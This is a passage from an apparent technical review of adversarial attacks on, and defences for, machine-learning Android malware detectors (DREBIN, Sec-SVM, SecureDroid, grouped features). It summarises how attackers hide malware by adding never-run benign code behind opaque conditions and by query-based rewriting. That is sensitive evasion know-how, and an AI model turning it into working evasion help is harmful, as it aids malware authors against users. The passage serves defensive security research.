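| Code | Suspicious API calls | Calls that can reach sensitive data, such as contacts |
| Code | Network addresses | Web and internet addresses in the code |

An app that asks to read text messages but not to send them, and looks up the phone's device number but not its subscriber number, has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 for those four features. A linear SVM adds up the weights of the features that are present. Demontis and colleagues found over a million features and kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps.

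Attackers can easily add features to an app, but removing them is harder. An extra permission in the manifest does not affect what the app already does, and an attacker can put a web address in a function that nothing calls. But an app that loses its permission to send texts can no longer send them, so Demontis and colleagues assumed that attackers remove nothing from the manifest. In the code, an attacker can hide an address by encrypting it and having the app decrypt it while running, or encrypt the part of the program that contains a suspicious call. The decryption code may look suspicious, and a mistake can make Android close the app.

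To test part of this reasoning, Demontis and colleagues rewrote about 1,500 malicious apps in seven ways using DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects apps from being copied or analysed. Encrypting whole parts of the program hid the most API calls, but the manifest features barely changed. Every detector they tried still caught at least 90% of the rewritten apps at a false positive rate of 1%. DexGuard is not designed to fool detectors, so this shows only that the detectors resist general rewriting.

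To use only features that attackers cannot remove, Demontis and colleagues trained a detector on 10,000 manifest features. It caught significantly less unaltered malware than the detectors that also used features from the code, and it usually did worse on the DexGuard apps too. An attacker could still add features to the manifest, which is the easiest edit of all.

Demontis and colleagues' main proposal, Sec-SVM, keeps the ordinary features but limits how large any weight can be, so no single feature moves the score much. When they edited the feature lists of malware with full knowledge of the weights, detection by the ordinary SVM fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM fell to that level after fifteen. With enough changes, however, the malware's feature lists became almost identical to those of benign apps. They concluded that the weakness then lies in the features themselves and no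 learning method can fix it.

### Keeping features that attackers would not bother to change

Chen, Hou and Ye (2017), in *SecureDroid*, addressed the features directly by estimating how much each one is worth to an attacker. Chen (2019) gives the method in full in the dissertation *Intelligent Malware Detection Using File-to-file Relations*. A feature is attractive to an attacker if it has a large weight w and a low cost of change c, so its importance is proportional to |w| / c. SecureDroid keeps each feature at random, with a probability that falls as this importance rises:

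P = λc(1 − ρ|w|)

The weights come from an ordinary classifier trained on all the features and are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chen set λ to 0.7 and ρ to 0.8 by experiment. The researchers assigned a cost by hand to each type of edit, with higher costs for removing a feature than for adding one, and for changing the manifest than for changing the code. The weights and costs below are invented.

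| Feature | Weight | Cost | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| API call with a strong influence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Permission with a strong influence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18% |
| API call with a weak influence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Permission with a weak influence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 58% |

Ordinary feature selection would keep the two features with a strong influence. SecureDroid usually drops them, because an attacker would change them first, and relies on many weaker features instead. A detector built from a single random draw of features performs poorly, so SecureDroid combines the votes of several. Chen tested the selection rule only within this combined system, comparing it with a similar system that chose its features purely at random.

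The data consisted of 4,729 benign and 3,317 malicious apps with 926 features: permissions, filtered intents, API calls, and the system classes the code creates objects from. The average app had 98 of these features. The strongest simulated attacker added or removed one feature at a time, choosing the change that damaged the detector most for the effort required. The table shows the share of malicious apps each system caught.

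| Features changed | Random selection | SecureDroid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 83.2% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 85.6% |
| 40 | 29.3% | 83.1% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 80.7% |

SecureDroid's advantage would probably be smaller in a comparison at equal false positive rates. Chen also reports F1 scores, and together with the detection rates they imply that about 4% of SecureDroid's alarms were false without an attack and about 25% at 50 changes. For random selection, the share fell from about 9% to about 4%. The attacks altered only the malicious apps, so a fixed detector would have raised the same false alarms in every test. The detector or its threshold must therefore have differed between tests.

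Chen also compared SecureDroid with a detector whose features were selected for both accuracy and security, as in WAFS. That detector's performance fell sharply as the attacker's budget grew. Chen attributes this to its reliance on a carefully chosen subset of features, which stopped helping once the attacker could change enough of them.

SecureDroid's weak point is the cost it assigns to changing each feature. The cost depends on the type of feature and not on what the app does, so permission to send texts has the same cost in a game that doesn't need it as in malware that makes money from text messages. Chen lists the hand-set costs as a limitation. The attacks used the same costs as the defence and edited feature lists without building any apps, so the tests could not reveal errors in the costs.

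### Four limits on a rewritten app

Finding out what attackers can change requires changing real apps. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that a realizable attack must satisfy, then built an attack on DREBIN that satisfies them.

| Constraint | Requirement | How the Android attack meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the edits automatically | It adds code from benign apps and removes nothing |
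| Preserved semantics | The app passes tests that show it still behaves as before | The added code sits behind a condition that is never true, so it never runs |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the app finds nothing odd | The added code comes in complete pieces from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The edits survive clean-up tools that use no machine learning | The condition is too hard for such a tool to analyse |

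The last constraint rules out some easy additions that Demontis and colleagues described. A simple check can find a web address in a function that nothing calls, or a permission that no code uses, and delete it before the detector sees the app. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore put their added code behind conditions that are never true, built from random logic puzzles with about 40 yes/no variables. A clean-up tool would have to solve the puzzle to prove that the code never runs. In 100 million trial runs, none of the conditions was true.

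In the extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the robustness to preprocessing constraint with "absent artifacts", which requires that the attacker's edits leave no telltale traces.

### Features that come along with an edit

Borrowed code rarely changes only the feature the attacker wanted. A call to a system function needs valid inputs, and those may come from other calls, which DREBIN also records. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as η:

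φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here x is the feature list of the original app z, T is the series of edits, and δ is the change the attacker intended. The side effects come from making the app work, so they can raise or lower the detector's score.

For example, suppose a malicious app scores 1.5 and the detector labels anything below 0 benign. The attacker borrows code to add a web address with a weight of −2, which alone would bring the score to −0.5. The code also contains a suspicious call with a weight of +0.7 and a new screen with a weight of −0.4, so the score becomes −0.2 and the app is still labeled benign. Suppose another malicious app also scores 1.5 but already has a screen of the same name. The borrowed screen then doesn't lower the score, which ends at 0.2, and the same code fails to hide the malware.

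Attackers cannot predict exactly what an edit will do to every app. Pierazzi and colleagues first insert each piece of borrowed code into a nearly empty app and record all the features it adds.

### When a real attack must exist

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a realizable attack requires a feature-space attack. They also proved that a feature-space attack guarantees a realizable one if the attacker knows edits that can change any feature by any permitted amount without changing the others. Images meet this condition, but apps generally do not, because edits to an app have side effects on other features. If the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can limit the search to those.

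Whether a feature is conserved depends on the edits available to the attacker. A suspicious API call looks conserved if the attacker can only delete it, since the malware needs it, but not if the attacker can encrypt the part of the program that contains it. It also depends on the tests, because a feature that seems essential in one set of tests may be unnecessary for harm that those tests do not cover.

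The necessary condition is useful to a defender because if no feature-space attack can succeed while the conserved features stay fixed, no real attack can succeed under the same limits. Training PDF detectors on simulated attacks that leave the conserved features fixed aims to create this situation. The conclusion fails if the list of conserved features is too long, because a real attacker can then change features that the simulated one can't.

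Conserved features also give no protection against an attacker who keeps them and adds others. The attack on DREBIN removes nothing, so the rewritten app still has every permission and call that the malware needs. DREBIN sums positive and negative weights, so enough added signs of a harmless app outweigh the signs of malware.

### Rewriting 170,000 apps' worth of malware

Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They trained the detectors on two thirds of the apps and drew the attack targets from the rest. On the 5,952 unaltered malicious test apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, so Sec-SVM's extra security reduced detections by about 23% even without an attack.

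In the first of the attack's two stages, Pierazzi and colleagues took the 500 features that DREBIN weighted most strongly towards benign and copied code containing each one from five benign apps. To copy a screen, for instance, they took its code and everything needed to open it. They discarded any piece whose features added up to a malicious score.

In the second stage, the attack takes one malicious app at a time, ranks the stored pieces by how much each would lower the app's score, and picks them in order until the total score would be benign. A piece may add at most one new permission, and not one that Android classes as dangerous, because early versions of the attack produced apps with suspiciously many permissions. The attack then inserts all the chosen pieces at once and extracts the features again to confirm that the app's score is benign.

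Every app that the software managed to rewrite evaded its detector, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which FlowDroid, the program analysis tool that the attack uses, made an error. FlowDroid ran without error on 89.5% of apps when the target was DREBIN and 80.4% when it was Sec-SVM. These figures fell to 85% and 73.3% when the attack aimed for a score typical of clearly benign apps instead of one that barely passed as benign. Pierazzi and colleagues reasonably regard the failures as bugs in a research tool, but an attacker using the same tool today would still be unable to rewrite some apps.

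Sec-SVM was designed to make attackers change many features, and they had to change more than 50 on average to evade it, but this made little practical difference. The rewritten apps had similar statistics whichever detector they were built to evade, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Rewriting an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about half an hour. One piece of borrowed code can add many features at once, so counting changed features badly overstates the attacker's effort.

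The evidence that the rewritten apps still do harm is indirect. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, to check that it did not crash. They argued that the malicious behaviour was unchanged because the added code never runs, but they did not observe that behaviour itself. The argument is strong for an attack that only adds code, and would be weaker for one that deletes or replaces parts of the app.

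Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately tested apps from the same period as the training data. Detectors make more mistakes on newer malware, so a test on newer apps could not have separated those mistakes from the effect of the attack.

Cortellazzi and colleagues repeated the work on 150,000 apps and also tried adversarial training. They still concluded that criminals could realistically offer automatic rewriting as a service, because it produces thousands of apps that evade detection, taking a few minutes for each.

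Herzog and colleagues' Android tests showed that a monotone detector removes the attack's main advantage. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest getting around this by starting with a benign app and adding as little malicious code as possible. They could not test the idea because they had no collection of apps with the malicious lines marked. The malicious code would still add its own features, so success would depend on whether those few features triggered the detector.

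### Grouping features that appear together

Attackers can change many features at once by adding borrowed code, but changing a single feature is even easier. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection* (Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy, 2024) replaces DREBIN's features with groups of features that tend to occur in the same apps, so that changing one feature in a group usually has no effect.

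The method first computes the correlation between every pair of features in the training apps. The features most correlated with the others become primary features, and each starts a group. Every other feature joins the group of the primary feature to which it has the strongest chain of correlations. A chain's strength is the lowest correlation in it, and the strength of the chosen chain becomes the feature's weight. The correlations in this example are invented.

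| Feature | Correlations | Weight in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send texts (primary) | | 1 |
| Call that sends a text | 0.8 with the permission | 0.8 |
| Filter for incoming texts | 0.5 with the permission, 0.7 with the call | 0.7 |

The filter is only weakly correlated with the permission, but the chain through the call has links of 0.7 and 0.8, so its strength is 0.7. The whole group becomes one new feature, which is 1 if

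σ(Σ wⱼxⱼ) > θ, where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

and 0 otherwise. Each xⱼ is 1 if the app has that feature and wⱼ is its weight. With the threshold θ at 0.75, the weights have to add up to more than about 1.1. An app with the permission alone scores 1, so the new feature stays at 0. Any two of the three features switch it on.

This resembles Li and Vorobeychik's merging of synonyms, except that Bostani and colleagues merge features that occur together rather than features that can replace one another. If an attacker replaces the call that sends a text with an equivalent one, the method doesn't guarantee that both calls are in the same group.

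The new features are monotone when an attacker only adds code, because all their weights are positive and extra features can switch a group on but never off. The detector as a whole is not monotone, because it is still a linear SVM with positive and negative weights. An attacker can look for a group that counts as a sign of a harmless app and add enough of its members to switch it on.

### Attacks on the grouped features

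Bostani and colleagues used 50,000 apps from Pierazzi and colleagues' collection for training and 30,000 for testing, and started from DREBIN's 10,000 most common features. They compared their detector with the original DREBIN, Sec-SVM, and a version of DREBIN that kept only the 500 most influential features.

Each detector was tested against two realistic attacks on 500 malicious apps. The gradient-based attack, Pierazzi and colleagues' method, uses full knowledge of the detector. For the grouped features, Bostani and colleagues adapted it to pick out the groups that matter most and find borrowed code that covers them. The query-based attack, EvadeDroid, uses no knowledge of the detector's internals. It adds code from benign apps that resemble the malware and keeps an addition only if the detector's response improves for the attacker. It was limited to ten queries per app and a 50% increase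 in app size.

| Detector | Unaltered malware caught | Accuracy on unaltered apps | Still caught, gradient-based attack | Still caught, query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 87.2% | 96.7% | 0% | 26.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0% | 95.3% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| DREBIN, 500 features | 79.5% | 95.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Grouped features | 77.5% | 95.1% | 13.8% | 87.0% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 55 percentage points over Sec-SVM was against the query-based attack. Against the gradient-based attack, the gain was 7.2 points, and 86% of the malicious apps still evaded detection. The attacker had to add more features, an average of 86 compared with 38 for Sec-SVM and 9 for DREBIN, but the earlier results show that feature counts are a poor measure of effort.

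Grouping lowered accuracy on unaltered apps by only 1.6 points, but this understates the loss in malware detection because the test set had five benign apps for every malicious one. DREBIN missed about 13% of the malware and the grouped detector missed about 22%, with nearly the same false positive rate. On 5,000 malicious apps, that is nearly 500 extra misses even without an attack. Sec-SVM had a similar loss on unaltered apps.

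Bostani and colleagues attribute the 73-point gap between the two attacks on the same detector to the difference in the attackers' knowledge. The thresholds probably contribute as well. Adding one or two features to a group often leaves the grouped feature unchanged, so the detector's response stays the same and the query gives the attacker no guidance. Consistent with this, EvadeDroid applied one addition on average against the grouped detector, compared with 2.5 against Sec-SVM. An attacker who had more than ten queries, or who tested several additions together, would probably do better than 13%.

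Bostani and colleagues also tested the detectors on apps that the attacks had built to evade the original DREBIN, which represents an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. The grouped detector caught 98% of the gradient-based apps and 95% of the query-based ones, while Sec-SVM caught 98% and 72%. Grouping works well against this kind of attacker.

### Does correlation show that malware needs a feature?

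Bostani and colleagues say each group reflects something an app does, such as sending a text message. If that were right, a group could serve as a conserved feature like those found by experiment with the PDF sandbox procedure, but discovered automatically.

Some correlations come from rules that an attacker has to obey. An Android app cannot send a text directly without the matching permission, so the call that sends the text and the permission occur together in working apps. Other correlations only reflect how developers build apps. The group of features that the detector treated as the strongest sign of a harmless app contained three screens whose names begin with the same word, three addresses belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba and its shopping site Taobao, and one permission. Bostani and colleagues present this group as related to functionality, unlike the original DREBIN's strongest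 sign of a harmless app, which was a link to Google's app store.

The names suggest a simpler explanation, that these features come together in a ready-made component many developers include. An attacker could include it too and get the whole group at once, so grouping only makes it harder to add one feature without the others.

Permission to use the internet is more common in benign apps than in malicious ones, and DREBIN had learned to treat it as a sign that an app was benign. When Bostani and colleagues added the permission to malicious test apps that lacked it, DREBIN's detection rate on those apps fell from 96.4% to 86.3%, while the grouped detector's rate did not change. This test shows that the grouped detector no longer relied on that permission, but not whether any malware needs the features that the detector relies on instead.

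Correlation between features does not show which ones malware needs. In the PDF experiments, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS and /Names/JavaScript/Names/S always appeared together, so grouping features by correlation would put them in the same group, although malware needed only the first.

Benign apps also made up 90% of the training data, so the groups largely reflect how harmless software is built. Calculating correlations among malicious apps alone would bring the groups closer to what malware does, but they would still reflect the habits of the people who wrote it. Bostani and colleagues note that the groups need updating as malware changes, and that they did not study how the choice of threshold affects accuracy and robustness.

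In a deletion test, careless deletions would crash Android apps, as they crash Windows programs. Android checks an app's code while it runs and closes the app if, for example, a call receives an input of the wrong type. Removing a call together with everything that depends on it would reduce such crashes, and the program analysis that Pierazzi and colleagues used to extract complete pieces of code already traces those dependencies.
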